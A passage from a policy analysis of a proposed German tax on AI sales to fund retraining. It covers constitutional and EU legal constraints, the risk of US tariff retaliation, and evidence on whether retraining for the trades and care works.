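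The tax would make productivity more expensive, as Janik warns in Mittelstand Cafe, but its effect on the spread of AI could be small. If German customers use 1% less AI for every 1% that it costs more, a 3% tax passed on in full would reduce use by about 3%. At this year's growth in AI platform sales, the market would make that up in about three weeks, or in two and a half months with a 10% tax. KfW (2026), the state development bank, lists missing skills, lack of time, poor data and doubts about security and reliability among the main obstacles to AI, and a slightly lower price would not remove any of them.

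Private users are more sensitive to price. In Bitkom's survey, 49% of AI users ruled out ever paying, and another 29% could imagine doing so. Because these users can easily switch to a free version, sellers might keep subscription prices unchanged and recover the tax from business customers instead. This would suit Wildberger's purpose better than critics of pass-through allow, because businesses that use AI also gain from it. For example, a tax on sellers would make an insurer that replaces its call centre with a chatbot contribute to retraining only by raising the price of model access.

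## What German and EU law allow

Germany could lawfully tax AI sales, but the federal government would probably have to leave the revenue to the states. A special levy reserved for retraining seems closer to what Wildberger wants, but the Federal Constitutional Court would probably strike it down. EU law is less of an obstacle, as long as the tax treats German and foreign sellers alike.

### A tax or a special levy

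A tax funds general government spending, and the payer gets nothing specific in return. A special levy (*Sonderabgabe*) is charged to a particular group on top of its ordinary taxes, and the money goes into a separate fund. The Bundestag's research service compared the two in *Abgabe für Online-Plattformen* (Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages, 2025), a paper prompted by the plan for a platform levy. It notes that the courts classify a charge by its content, so parliament can't turn a tax into a levy by renaming it.

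Parliament can only introduce a tax that fits one of the types listed in the Basic Law, Germany's constitution. It can impose a special levy if it has the power to legislate on the subject, such as the economy, but it must justify why the group charged should pay for something that taxpayers would normally fund.

### The nuclear fuel tax

From 2011 to 2016 Germany charged the operators of nuclear power plants €145 for every gram of uranium or plutonium they put into a reactor. The tax raised €6.285 billion. The law called it a consumption tax, a type whose revenue belongs entirely to the federal government.

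In 2017 the Constitutional Court declared the nuclear fuel tax law void from the beginning. Article 106 of the Basic Law lists the types of tax and assigns the revenue from each to the federal government, the states or both. According to the court's abstract (Federal Constitutional Court, 2017), parliament may not invent a type outside this list, because it would then be unclear who should receive the money. The nuclear fuel tax did not qualify as a consumption tax, which is aimed at private individuals' spending, because it taxed a means of production. Two judges disagreed with the reasoning and would have allowed the federal government to invent a tax with the Bundesrat's consent, which this law did not have.

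The SPD-Bundestagsfraktion's *Besteuerung der Atomwirtschaft* (2017) put the refund at about €6.3 billion, plus interest that the finance ministry estimated at €1 billion to €1.5 billion. One company later went back to the court over interest on €54.7 million it had paid in 2016 (Federal Constitutional Court, 2022).

An AI tax that failed in the same way would cost less to refund. Six years of revenue at €76 million a year come to about €460 million, which the state would already have spent on courses. The refund would go to the AI sellers, who owed the tax, even if their customers had paid half of it through higher prices.

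### Which type of tax it could be

The court interprets the listed types of tax broadly. The full judgment, Bundesverfassungsgericht (2017), cites Germany's past consumption taxes on salt, vinegar, playing cards and lamps. Four of the listed tax types might apply to AI.

| Type | Who receives the money | Bundesrat consent | Fit with an AI revenue tax |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consumption tax | Federal government | Not needed | Possible for private subscriptions, poor for business use |
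| General turnover tax | Federal government, states and municipalities | Needed | Doubtful, because it would cover only one product |
| Transaction tax | States | Needed | Best |
| Surcharge on income and corporation tax | Federal government | Not needed | Only if the tax is based on profit |

The third column is based on the rule that the Bundesrat must consent to a federal tax law if any of the revenue goes to the states or municipalities. Otherwise, the Bundesrat can object, but the Bundestag can overrule the objection.

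A federal finance minister would prefer a consumption tax because the federal government would keep all the revenue. But the hypothetical AI company makes €60 million of its €100 million in sales to businesses, which use language models as a means of production, just as nuclear power plants use fuel rods. Traditional consumption taxes also apply to goods, so even a tax on private chatbot subscriptions would be legally uncertain. In addition, a consumption tax is meant to be borne by consumers in the end, and the court found no such intention in the explanatory material on the nuclear fuel tax. Wildberger has expressed the opposite intention by saying that companies profiting from AI have a duty to contribute, and a company suing over the tax would certainly quote him.

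VAT is a general turnover tax. Charging an AI tax on the full sale price without deductions would not by itself rule it out, because Germany's turnover tax worked that way until 1967. The difficulty is that an AI tax would cover only one kind of software, whereas the earlier tax covered sales in general.

Transaction taxes fall on particular dealings, and the betting tax is the closest precedent for an AI revenue tax. The federal parliament passed it, but the states receive the revenue (Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages 2019). In 2021 parliament added a 5.3% tax on stakes at online slot machines, which foreign operators also owe if the player is in Germany. One taxpayer argued that the federal parliament had no power to introduce it, but the highest tax court rejected the argument and dismissed the case (Bundesfinanzhof 2025). The slot machine tax is very close to an AI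 revenue tax because it falls on what people in Germany pay for an online service, often to a company abroad. The precedent is good but not final, because the Constitutional Court has not ruled on the tax.

Because the states would get the revenue, parliament would also have to show that a federal law is necessary, for example to keep Germany a single economic area. That should not be hard, since without a federal law the states could introduce up to sixteen different AI taxes.

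The states would then receive the money, even though the Federal Employment Agency pays for most retraining. In return, the federal government could ask for a larger share of VAT, which the Basic Law permits, but the states would have to agree. It could also seek a constitutional amendment to add an AI tax to the Basic Law's list of taxes, but this would require a two-thirds majority in both chambers.

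### Reserving the money for retraining

German budget law pools all revenue to pay for all spending. This lets parliament set priorities every year and stops ministries from treating particular taxes as their own. A statute can make an exception by reserving a tax for a purpose, and the charge remains a tax. The Constitutional Court has accepted this in individual cases. The research service cites the ecological tax reform of 1999, which tied revenue from taxes on electricity and mineral oil to the pension system. The court would object only if parliament reserved an unreasonable part of the budget in this way, and a tax that adds 0.02% to federal revenue is far too small for that.

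The law would allow a retraining clause, at least for money the federal government receives. If the states receive the money, a federal rule on how to spend it would limit their control over their own budgets.

The clause would also not guarantee more money for retraining. If the AI tax brought in €76 million for retraining, parliament could cut what it would otherwise have spent on retraining by the same amount and still comply, and no more people would get a course. Only a rule that also protected existing spending would prevent this, and a later parliament could repeal that rule with an ordinary majority.

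### Why a special levy would probably fail

A special levy doesn't have to be on the list of taxes, and its revenue can't go into the general budget. But the Constitutional Court has set strict conditions, which the law faculty at Universität Bonn summarises. The levy must serve a purpose beyond raising money. The payers must form a homogeneous group that is clearly distinct from the general public and has a special responsibility for the task. The state must spend the money in the group's interest. According to Kirchhof (2016), the outline of a legal opinion for the digital industry, the levy must also appear in the budget documents and parliament must review it regularly.

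The film levy met these conditions. Cinemas, video companies and television channels pay it to support German film production, and the link to cinemas is clear because they need films to show. Cinemas pay a share of each screen's ticket sales, which shows that a special levy can be based on turnover. One cinema operator sued over a bill of €14,748.30 for about half a year (Bundesverwaltungsgericht, 2011). Large cinema chains lost a complaint at the Constitutional Court in 2014. *FFG Film Levy Consistent With Constitution* (Zur, 2014) reports that the court counted the levy as economic law, for which the federal parliament is responsible. The cinemas had called it cultural policy, which is a matter for the states.

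Companies based abroad can also be subject to such a levy. Germany extended the film levy to foreign streaming services, and an EU court rejected Netflix's challenge as inadmissible, according to the internet industry association eco.

AI companies could perhaps count as a homogeneous group if the law covered only sellers of general-purpose models. Their responsibility for retraining is harder to establish. When an insurer replaces its call centre with a chatbot, it makes the decision and saves the wages. The AI company sells it a tool, as software companies have done for decades. AI products are often marketed as a replacement for human work, which could be a reason to hold their sellers responsible, but this would have to be true of the group as a whole.

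The levy would most likely fail the last condition. Wildberger wants office workers to move into the skilled trades and care, which would benefit those workers and the care homes and heating engineers who can't find staff, but not AI companies such as OpenAI. If the levy instead paid for courses in using AI at work, AI companies would gain customers and the levy might meet the condition, but it would then subsidise demand for the products it was meant to tax.

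The condition also applies after the state has collected the money. Banks paid into a German rescue fund from 2011 to 2014, and politicians have argued for years about what to do with the remainder. *Die Verwendung der Restmittel im Restrukturierungsfonds* (2025) recounts that experts told the Bundestag's finance committee the money still had to benefit the banks but could go to an older bank rescue fund to repay debt. The tax lawyer Gregor Kirchhof (2025) considers even that transfer unconstitutional.

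Employers would be a more promising group to charge than AI companies. The training levy of 1976 was meant to make them pay for apprenticeships if there were too few places. The Constitutional Court struck the law down in 1980 because the Bundesrat had not consented, but it accepted employers as a group responsible for vocational training. In 2003 a trade union leader proposed charging €1,450 a year to every firm that could train apprentices but didn't, to fund 200,000 places at a cost of €1.8 billion. No nationwide levy has overcome both the legal and the political obstacles, as Barczak and Pieroth (2021) note in an opinion on a state training fund for Bremen. An employer levy for retraining would at least apply to the insurer with the chatbot, but it would no longer be a tax on AI revenue.

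### EU law and the Hungarian turnover taxes

EU countries may not introduce a second VAT. The Court of Justice of the European Union identifies a VAT by four features, which it repeated in *Vodafone Magyarország* (2020): the tax applies generally to goods and services, is proportional to their price, is charged at every stage of production and sale, and lets businesses deduct the tax they paid at earlier stages. The rule allows a tax that lacks any one of these features.

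An AI tax would lack the first defining feature of VAT, general application, because it would cover only AI. Germany could therefore let start-ups that resell access to models deduct the tax their supplier has already paid. This would make the AI tax resemble VAT more closely, but would not make it illegal.

The Vodafone case concerned a Hungarian tax on the turnover of telephone companies. They paid nothing on their first 500 million forints of turnover (about €1.5 million), 4.5% on turnover from there to 5 billion and 6.5% on anything above that. The companies that paid nothing all had Hungarian owners, while most of those that reached the top rate had foreign owners. Vodafone argued that the tax was hidden discrimination, illegal state aid and a forbidden second VAT. Tesco, which had the highest turnover of any retail chain in Hungary, made similar arguments against a tax on shops and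 also invoked the freedom to provide services, according to VATupdate. The shop tax rate increased with turnover, from 0.1% to 2.5% on the part above 100 billion forints, as Budapest Business Journal's *CJEU rules Hungary sectoral taxes compatible with EU rules* reports.

The judges upheld both taxes. They held that a country may tax turnover at rising rates because turnover is a neutral criterion and gives some indication of a company's ability to pay. Foreign companies paid most of the tax because they dominated the market. The zero band applied to every company, so Vodafone also paid nothing on its first 500 million forints of turnover. The telephone tax was not a second VAT either, since it was not charged at each stage of production and distribution and allowed no deductions.

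The tax advisers' association CFE called the ruling especially important for digital services taxes in its *Opinion Statement ECJ-TF 2/2020* (2020). The ruling would help Germany too, because most large AI sellers are foreign for the same reason that Hungary's telephone companies were. But it protects only a neutral law, so one that named "international" technology groups as its target would probably be challenged in court. In 2014, in an earlier case about the shop tax, the court had objected to steep rates on the combined turnover of linked companies, which meant that a shop chain paid on sales it had not made itself. A worldwide threshold of €750 million would also be based on the whole group's turnover. It is less risky, since the company would still pay only on its own German sales, but exempting every company's first €25 million of German sales is safer.

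American companies could bring such a suit through their Irish subsidiaries, which are free to provide services across the EU. On the day of the Vodafone ruling, the court also decided a case that Google's Irish subsidiary had brought over Hungary's advertising tax. It held that Hungary could require foreign sellers to register, but that its fines for not registering were disproportionate. Germany would have to keep its penalties for foreign companies in line with those for domestic ones.

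EU state aid rules forbid governments from favouring some companies without the European Commission's approval. Vodafone could not use these rules to avoid its tax bill, because the revenue went into the general budget and did not fund an advantage for anyone else. In 2021 the court also rejected the Commission's claim that the progressive rates of Hungary's advertising tax and a Polish retail tax were state aid.

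Reserving the revenue for retraining could raise a problem under EU state aid rules. If a law requires the state to spend a tax on a particular subsidy, and the revenue determines the size of that subsidy, an illegal subsidy can make the tax illegal too. Grants to employers for training their staff can be state aid, though EU rules allow them within limits. Paying for courses for unemployed people is legally safer because they are not companies.

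### Tax treaties

Germany's tax treaties would forbid an AI tax on sellers without a permanent establishment in Germany if it counted as a tax on income. The treaties cover taxes on income and wealth, so governments with digital services taxes argue that a tax on sales falls outside them. They are probably right about a flat tax of 3% of turnover. The argument weakens the more the tax depends on profit, which is a reason not to copy the British relief for companies with low margins.

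Staying outside the treaties has a price for the seller, because no treaty then obliges its home country to credit the German tax.

### The form with the fewest obstacles

A surcharge on corporation tax would be the legally safest choice. The Basic Law provides for it, the federal government keeps the revenue, the Bundesrat can't block it and the treaties already cover it. But it would leave untaxed nearly all the money Wildberger has in mind. The invented company's Munich office pays about €120,000 in corporation tax, so a 5% surcharge would raise only €6,000 from it, and German manufacturers would pay most of the rest of the surcharge.

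A transaction tax modelled on the betting tax has the best chance of being lawful among taxes that would apply to foreign AI sellers. Every seller would pay the same percentage of the fees it charges customers in Germany for access to general-purpose AI models, with its first €25 million exempt. At 3%, the invented company would owe €2.25 million.

Wildberger would have to give up the direct link between taxing AI companies and funding retraining. The states would receive the money, and although they run the vocational schools, they could spend it on roads instead. If they gave up some VAT revenue in return, the federal government could pay for retraining, but only as an ordinary budget item that it would have to defend every year.

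## How the United States responds to digital taxes

The United States treats taxes on the revenue of its technology companies as trade barriers and has often threatened tariffs over them. It prepared tariffs against seven countries in 2020 and 2021 but never collected them. A German AI tax would probably draw the same threat, and the German exports at risk are worth far more than the tax would raise.

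### How a Section 301 case works

The usual legal basis for a US response is Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974, which lets the Office of the US Trade Representative (USTR) act against foreign policies that harm American commerce. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974* (2026), USTR can open a case itself or on a company's petition. It must ask the foreign government for talks and let interested parties comment. In a case like the French one, it has 12 months to decide whether the policy is "unreasonable or discriminatory" and burdens American commerce. Because the policy need not be both unreasonable and discriminatory, USTR can still rule against a tax that treats American and European companies alike.

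If USTR finds against the policy, it usually publishes a list of the country's goods with a proposed tariff, takes comments and then sets the final list and rate. It can postpone the tariff for up to 180 days while the governments negotiate. The American importer pays the tariff at customs and recovers what it can by charging customers more or paying the foreign manufacturer less. The tariff can apply to goods unrelated to the dispute, so a handbag maker can lose sales because its country taxes Google.

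### France's digital tax, 2019 to 2021

France passed its 3% tax in July 2019, and USTR began investigating it the same month. VATupdate's *US issues findings of Section 301 investigation regarding France's Digital Services Tax* (2019) reports that in December USTR proposed tariffs of up to 100% on about $2.4 billion of French goods. The goods included champagne and cheese. USTR called the tax discriminatory because its thresholds and choice of services singled out American companies, and unreasonable partly because it fell on revenue instead of profit. An AI revenue tax would by definition fall on revenue, and it could easily single out American companies too.

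In January 2020 France agreed to delay collecting its digital tax, and the United States held back its tariffs. The final decision that July was much milder than the proposal. USTR's *Notice of Action in the Section 301 Investigation* (2020) set a 25% tariff on French goods worth about $1.3 billion a year. The goods included cosmetics, soaps and handbags, according to Kelley Drye's *U.S. Targets French Luxury and Beauty Imports in Response to Digital Tax*.

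USTR based the value of the goods on the list on how much the tax would raise. It expected France to tax about $15 billion of American companies' revenue in 2020, which at 3% comes to $450 million. A 25% tariff on $1.3 billion of goods would collect $325 million, which USTR described as comparable, though somewhat lower.

The tariff never took effect. USTR suspended it for 180 days, then suspended it again when that period ended in January 2021. USTR wanted a coordinated response to similar taxes in ten other jurisdictions, according to its *Suspension of Tariff Action in France Digital Services Tax Investigation* (2021). In March it dropped the case against one of these, the EU, because the EU had not adopted its tax. USTR proposed 25% tariffs on six countries, including Austria, Italy, Spain and the United Kingdom, again tied to the expected tax revenue, according to VATupdate's *USTR proposes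 25% punitive tariff* (2021). In June the Biden administration approved these tariffs and immediately suspended them.

In October 2021 the five European countries agreed with the United States that they could keep their taxes until the OECD's Pillar One plan took effect, and would then credit companies for part of what they had paid in the meantime. The United States ended its tariff actions in November. France thus kept its tax without its exporters paying tariffs over it. But USTR's *Section 301* page lists the November decision under a title that ends with "and Further Monitoring", and American law allows USTR to bring back tariffs from a case it is still monitoring.

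### Threats since 2025

President Trump reopened the dispute in February 2025, soon after returning to office. In a White House memorandum, he told USTR to consider renewing the old cases and investigating Canada's tax, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump administration warns France and other nations about tax on Big Tech*.

Canada dropped its 3% digital tax within months. The tax applied retroactively to 2022, and American companies expected to pay about $2 billion in the first instalment, due on 30 June 2025. Trump broke off trade talks on 27 June. Canada cancelled the tax two days later, and the talks resumed. This is the best evidence that the threats work, but Germany is less exposed to them. It sends about a tenth of its goods exports to the United States, while Canada sends about three quarters. Canada also gained little from the concession. Trump raised tariffs on many Canadian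 goods to 35% in August and broke off talks again in October over a television advertisement.

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a tax bill containing Section 899, which would have added five percentage points a year to American tax rates on investors and companies from countries with digital services taxes. On a $100 million dividend to a German parent company that pays 5% under the tax treaty, the tax would have risen from $5 million to $10 million in the first year and $25 million in the fourth. Congress removed the section in June after the G7 countries agreed to exempt American corporate groups from parts of the global minimum tax. The agreement did not settle the dispute over digital taxes, so a later Congress could revive the idea.

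The joint statement issued by the EU and the United States on 21 August 2025 capped American tariffs on most European goods at 15%. Both sides also undertook to address "unjustified digital trade barriers", without agreeing on what those were, and the EU made no promise on digital taxes. Four days later, Trump threatened to impose more tariffs on countries that had digital taxes or digital regulations, and to restrict exports of American chips to them. For an AI tax, the chip threat may matter more than the tariffs, because Mistral and Germany's own data centres depend on those chips.

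In a December 2025 post quoted in Accounting Today's *US threatens to retaliate against EU firms over digital tax*, USTR warned that American law allows "fees or restrictions on foreign services". It named DHL, SAP and Mistral among the European service companies that had long enjoyed free access to the American market. SAP, the German software group, earns roughly a third of its turnover of more than €30 billion there. A 3% fee on that revenue would cost SAP about €300 million a year, some four times what Germany could expect from a 3% AI tax.

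Trump's threats grew in 2026. *特朗普威胁对欧盟加征巨额报复性关税，为何又是“301调查”？* (冯, 2026) reports that in June he told France to drop its tax or face a 100% tariff on champagne and wine. On 26 June, almost four months before Wildberger's interview, he extended the threat to every country that introduces a digital services tax. CBS News' *Trump vows immediate 100% tariff if countries levy digital services tax* quotes him as promising the tariff "on any and all Goods", regardless of trade agreements. A German tax on ChatGPT subscriptions would not be a digital services tax in the usual European sense, but the White House seems very unlikely to respect the distinction.

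### Which powers the president still has

An immediate 100% tariff would be hard to impose lawfully. In February 2026 the Supreme Court ruled that IEEPA, the emergency powers law Trump had used for his largest tariffs, does not authorise tariffs. The main alternative laws are slower to use or narrower in scope.

| Law | What it allows | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| IEEPA (emergency powers) | No tariffs, according to the Supreme Court | Unavailable for tariffs |
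| Section 122 | Up to 15% for 150 days | Global 10% tariff expired in July |
| Section 232 | Tariffs on particular products for national security | In use |
| Section 301 | Tariffs or limits on services after an investigation | In use, now the main instrument |

USTR can move quickly. Its case about goods made with forced labour took just over four months. USTR reached a finding against 60 economies in 82 days, and the tariffs took effect only hours after it had settled them, according to Covington's *Current and Forthcoming Section 301 Trade Actions by the Trump Administration* (2026). EU goods have faced a 10% tariff under this case since 24 July, including the normal customs duty. On 25 November USTR proposed further tariffs on 14 trading partners over excess industrial capacity. Reuters' *US proposes tariffs over excess production* (2026) reports that the EU's rate would be capped at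 15%, and that nothing would take effect before a hearing on 25 January.

According to the Congressional Research Service, the second Trump administration had opened six Section 301 investigations by October 2026, none of them about a digital services tax. The closest was the investigation of Brazil, in which the Office of the US Trade Representative (USTR) criticised the country's rules on digital trade and electronic payments, among many other things, and imposed a 25% tariff in July. In April, the trade representative, Jamieson Greer, had said that his agency had "certain Section 301 potential actions in draft" against digital trade barriers (Hubacker, 2026, *Digital services taxes target of draft Section 301 actions, USTR says*). In July, a day after the EU fined Google €890 million, Trump announced an immediate investigation of EU fines on American technology companies (Superville and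 Binkley, 2026, *Trump says the US will investigate EU trade practices*). By early November, the EU investigation was still not among the six.

One of the six is directed at Germany alone. USTR opened it in June, while Germany was preparing to cut spending on medicines. It accuses Germany of paying too little for new drugs. The Bundestag approved the cuts anyway in July. The case is relevant to an AI tax because it shows that USTR will single out Germany over a domestic law that contains no tariff or import ban.

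### What Germany could lose

Germany sold goods worth about €160 billion to the United States in 2024, more than to any other country. Cars and car parts made up roughly a fifth of this.

The cost of retaliation depends mainly on whether the United States bases its tariffs on the size of the tax, as it planned to do with France, or targets a whole industry. The table compares the two for a 3% AI tax that raises €76 million a year, the middle estimate from earlier. In the first case, American companies pay 90% of the tax, and the United States puts an additional 25% tariff on $2.90 of goods for every dollar they pay, the same ratio as in 2020. In the second, the tariff applies to all German car exports to the United States, assumed to be worth €20 billion a year. Both columns assume that the tariff cuts sales of the affected goods by a fifth, that half of the lost turnover would have been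 wages and profits in Germany, and that the state would have received 40% of those in taxes and social contributions.

| | Matching the tax | Tariff on all German cars |
|---|---|---|
| Goods affected | €200 million | €20 billion |
| Lost sales | €40 million | €4 billion |
| Lost wages and profits in Germany | €20 million | €2 billion |
| Lost taxes and contributions | €8 million | €800 million |
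| Revenue from the AI tax | €76 million | €76 million |

If the United States retaliated with tariffs that matched the tax, the German state would keep most of the revenue, though exporters on the tariff list would have good reason to complain. If the United States put a tariff on cars, the state would lose more than ten times what the tax raised. Even with a one-in-ten chance of the car tariff, the tax would on average cost the state about as much as it brought in.

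The second column's assumptions are pessimistic, because carmakers would sell some of the cars to other buyers and some of the workers would find other jobs. Even half the loss, though, would be five times the revenue. A 100% tariff on all German exports to the United States would be about ten times worse.

American law requires USTR to match its response to the size of the tax only when it is obliged to act, and in the French case it had a choice. Cars might still be exempt from a retaliatory tariff, because they already fall under Section 232 and USTR exempted such goods from the forced labour tariffs. But the president could raise the Section 232 tariff on cars if he could defend the increase on national security grounds.

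### Whether a neutral or European tax would hold

Opponents of a national tax, such as economy minister Katherina Reiche, have long warned of the risk to trade. The figures above support them, at least while the tax would raise only €76 million, because it makes no sense to risk a dispute over €20 billion of car exports for that amount.

Supporters can reply that France, Italy, Spain, Austria and the United Kingdom have charged digital taxes for years without facing a tariff over them. Germany has no digital tax and still faces American tariffs and the case over drug prices. Giving up the tax would not end the pressure over digital policy. The American think tank ITIF argues in *The Case for Using Section 301 to Retaliate Against Discriminatory EU Policies* (2026) for an investigation of the EU's competition rules for large platforms if talks on them fail. This weakens the case for giving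 way in advance. But the five countries introduced their taxes before Trump's second term, and his threat of June 2026 is aimed at new ones.

A neutral design would help only a little. Germany could tax every seller of AI from the first euro of revenue, and its ministers could avoid calling the tax a charge on American giants, since USTR used similar remarks by French politicians as evidence in 2019. But then Mistral and small German suppliers would pay too, which a threshold is meant to prevent. American companies would still pay most of the tax because they make most of the sales. The EU's highest court accepted that explanation from Hungary, but its rulings do not bind USTR. Germany may have a better defence if Congress passes a tax on AI revenue like the one Greg Casar proposes, because USTR would then find it awkward to call the German version unreasonable.

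The EU has more bargaining power than Germany alone. It buys more services from the United States than it sells there, and since the end of 2023 its anti-coercion law has allowed it to restrict American services and investment in response to economic threats. Germany can't impose such restrictions itself because the EU makes trade policy for all its members. The law could in principle also protect a national tax, but a qualified majority of member governments would have to agree to a confrontation over money that only Germany receives.

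A joint tax would give all 27 EU countries a stake, though German exporters would still be the most exposed. Suppose American companies paid €4 billion of the €5 billion a year that António Costa expects from his digital tax. At the French ratio, the United States would put tariffs on about €11.6 billion of European goods. Germany provides around 30% of the EU's goods exports to America, so its share would be about €3.5 billion, compared with €200 million for a national AI tax. Germany would save more than €1 billion a year in contributions to the EU budget, but none of that would be reserved for retraining.

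The American midterm elections may not have reduced the risk as much as Mureșan hoped, because the Trump administration proposed its tariffs on 14 trading partners three weeks after the Republicans lost the elections. Wildberger wants to wait for growth first, which could delay an AI tax until after Trump's term ends in January 2029. That would lower the risk but not remove it, because the Biden administration also approved tariffs against six countries in 2021.

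## Retraining for skilled trades and care: need, cost and results

A 3% AI tax would expose Germany to legal and trade risks but pay for little retraining. Full retraining for a new occupation costs roughly €90,000 per person, including living support, so €76 million a year would cover about 840 people. AI seems to have eliminated few jobs in Germany so far. The clearest decline in employment is among people in their early twenties, who usually need a first job rather than retraining.

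### Exposure to AI and lost jobs

An occupation is exposed to AI if AI could do many of its tasks or change how people do them. Virginia Sondergeld, an economist at the job site Indeed and a guest researcher at the research institute DIW, said in an interview with DIW Wochenbericht (2026) that generative AI could wholly or partly transform more than 83% of the skills used in software development and over 70% of those used in accounting. Care, childcare and construction are much less exposed. Wildberger expects AI to replace many programming jobs and sees call-centre jobs at risk too, according to Basic Tutorials' *Digital Minister Wildberger*.

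Exposure does not show how many people will lose their jobs. An accountant whose software now does the bookkeeping may spend the time advising clients. Sondergeld points out that the demand for staff also depends on costs, regulation and company culture. Many employers don't use AI. Friedrich and Kagerl (2026), in *Jeder vierte Betrieb nutzt mittlerweile generative KI*, put the share of German workplaces using generative AI in 2025 at 24%. Bitkom's more recent figure of 41% leaves out the smallest companies. The Institute for Employment Research (IAB), part of the Federal Employment Agency, found that 88% of workplaces without AI saw no use for it.

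Knauth's *Ifo: KI-Effekt am Arbeitsmarkt* (2026) reports a comparison of employment and hiring in 140 occupations by the Munich research institute ifo. Since 2022, employment has risen by 1.8% in occupations exposed to AI and fallen by 6.4% in the others. But the number of 20- to 24-year-olds working full-time in the most exposed occupations fell by 14%, from about 279,000 to 239,000. ifo's president, Clemens Fuest, sees no broad job losses from AI so far, but says in ifo Institut's *Frühindikator zeigt starke Wirkung von KI auf Berufschancen von Einsteigern* (2026) that people starting their careers feel the change first.

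IAB's *KI bisher kein Jobkiller, aber Berufseinsteiger zunehmend betroffen* (2026), published on the day of Wildberger's interview, is more reassuring. Among 20- to 29-year-olds, full-time employment fell by 1.2 percentage points more in highly exposed occupations than in less exposed ones. The link with AI is not statistically significant, though it is getting stronger. IAB thinks the weak economy did more damage. The number of young people working in occupations in struggling sectors fell by 4.2% between 2022 and 2025.

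The two institutes' results are compatible because they measure different things. ifo's 14% is the fall in a younger group in the most exposed occupations, while IAB's 1.2 points are the difference between two kinds of occupation. ifo's 40,000 missing young workers were not necessarily dismissed, because workers also leave the age group as they get older. A programmer who was 24 in 2022 is 28 now and is no longer counted. If companies hire fewer graduates to replace her, the figure falls even if nobody loses a job.

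IAB found that employment of people in their thirties grew by almost 6 percentage points more in occupations highly exposed to AI than in other occupations. Among people aged 40 to 64, the difference was about 5 points. This is awkward for Wildberger's plan, because retraining is mainly for people who already have an occupation, and a programme that moved them into less exposed work would move them away from the occupations that have grown. However, these averages cover occupations with very different trends, and those that shrank probably include many factory jobs that nobody wants to retrain people for.

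*Künstliche Intelligenz und Arbeitsmarkt* (2026), by the Halle economic research institute IWH, shows that vacancies fell more in knowledge, technical and creative occupations than in others, and that more programmers are looking for work. IWH could not tell whether AI or the weak economy was responsible. IAB also found a negative link between exposure to AI and young people's employment in manufacturing and in jobs that don't require a degree, so graduates may not be the main group affected.

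The need for retraining could grow. In a survey reported in heise online's *Ifo survey*, more than a quarter of companies expected AI to lead to job cuts within five years, and only 5.2% expected it to create jobs. *Künstliche Intelligenz* (Zika, Hassemer and colleagues, 2025) compares a model of the German economy that continues past trends with one in which companies invest in AI, save labour and materials, and develop new products. After 15 years, the AI version has lost about 790,000 jobs that exist in the first version and gained about as many others. It has 120,000 fewer workers in business services, which include call centres and secretarial work, and 110,000 more in IT services.

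These numbers follow from the scenario's assumptions and are not a forecast. If German companies fail to develop new AI products, the balance becomes much worse. Zika and colleagues also expect upheaval on this scale to become visible only after ten years, but it could come sooner. Still, the scenario can help estimate how many people Germany might need to retrain. A loss of 790,000 jobs over 15 years is about 53,000 a year. Many of those affected would retire or find similar work without a long course. If one in five needed full retraining, Germany would have to retrain about 10,500 people a year.

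### How Germany pays for retraining now

An unemployed office worker who wants to become an electrician can already apply for public funding. If her caseworker agrees that she needs the training, the Federal Employment Agency gives her a voucher (*Bildungsgutschein*) that covers fees, travel and childcare for an approved course. While she trains, she receives unemployment benefit of 60% of her former net pay, or 67% if she has children. For courses that lead to a full qualification, the agency adds €150 a month, €1,000 for passing the intermediate exam and €1,500 for passing the final one.

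Companies can also get help with training existing staff if the course lasts more than 120 hours. The standard shares depend on the company's size.

| Employees | Agency's share of course fees | Agency's share of wages during training |
|---|---|---|
| Under 50 | 100% | 75% |
| 50 to 499 | 50% | 50% |
| 500 or more | 25% | 25% |

A further benefit, the *Qualifizierungsgeld*, has been available since 2024 for workforces facing structural change. The agency replaces 60% or 67% of the net pay that employees lose during training, and the employer pays for the course. The training must prepare employees for a lasting job in the same company, so an insurer can use the benefit to retrain call-centre staff as claims handlers but not as nurses.

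Employers and employees finance most of this through unemployment insurance contributions of 2.6% of wages, split equally between them. In recent years the agency has spent roughly €3 billion to €4 billion a year on further training, including benefits and wage subsidies. Around 300,000 people start a course each year, though most take courses shorter than full retraining. A 3% AI tax would thus add about 2% to the present budget. The agency has needed federal loans to cover its deficits, which adds to the risk that the tax would only replace existing money.

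Full retraining usually takes two years, because adults skip a third of a three-year apprenticeship. It takes 28 months for electricians and heating engineers, whose apprenticeships last three and a half years, and three years for nurses. A training provider typically charges about €15,000 to €30,000 for a two-year course. Retraining inside a company is cheaper, since the company does the teaching and the public vocational school is free.

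For most people the harder problem is living on less while they retrain. Enzo Weber, an economist at IAB, says it is unrealistic to expect people with families to return to an apprenticeship paying a few hundred euros a month after 20 years in a job. In *Digitalisierung und Regulierung am Arbeitsmarkt* (2023), he calls for student aid designed for people in mid-career. The present benefit is more generous than apprentice pay, but a single office worker's income would still fall from about €2,400 a month to €1,600, including the €150 supplement, for two years.

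### Whether retraining works

The share of graduates who find work is a poor measure of a course's success, because people who sign up for a long course may be more determined than those who don't. Better studies compare participants with unemployed people of similar age, education and work history who did not start a course. Even these studies can't fully correct for motivation, because official records don't include it.

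Nearly all of these studies find that participants do worse at first. Someone in a full-time course can't take a job and has little reason to look for one, while some of the comparison group find work within months. Economists call this the lock-in effect, and it lasts longest for the longest courses.

In *Employment and Earnings Effects of Awarding Training Vouchers in Germany* (2017), Doerr, Fitzenberger and colleagues compared unemployed people who received a training voucher in 2003 or 2004 with similar people who did not. Four to seven years later, voucher recipients were only slightly more likely to have a job and on average earned no more. The results were clearly better for low-skilled people and for courses that led to a vocational qualification. The office workers in Wildberger's proposal would take that kind of course, but most already have a qualification, so they would probably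 gain less than people without one.

Studies of full retraining are more encouraging. In *Labour market effects of retraining for the unemployed* (2018), Kruppe and Lang used German employment records to compare courses by the occupation they led to. After the lock-in period, retraining raised the probability of having a job by up to about 20 percentage points. In *Can the unemployed be trained to care for the elderly?* (2019), Dauth and Lang studied the path Wildberger has in mind. They found that both short courses and full retraining in elderly care improved participants' chances of employment for years afterwards, and that many stayed in the sector.

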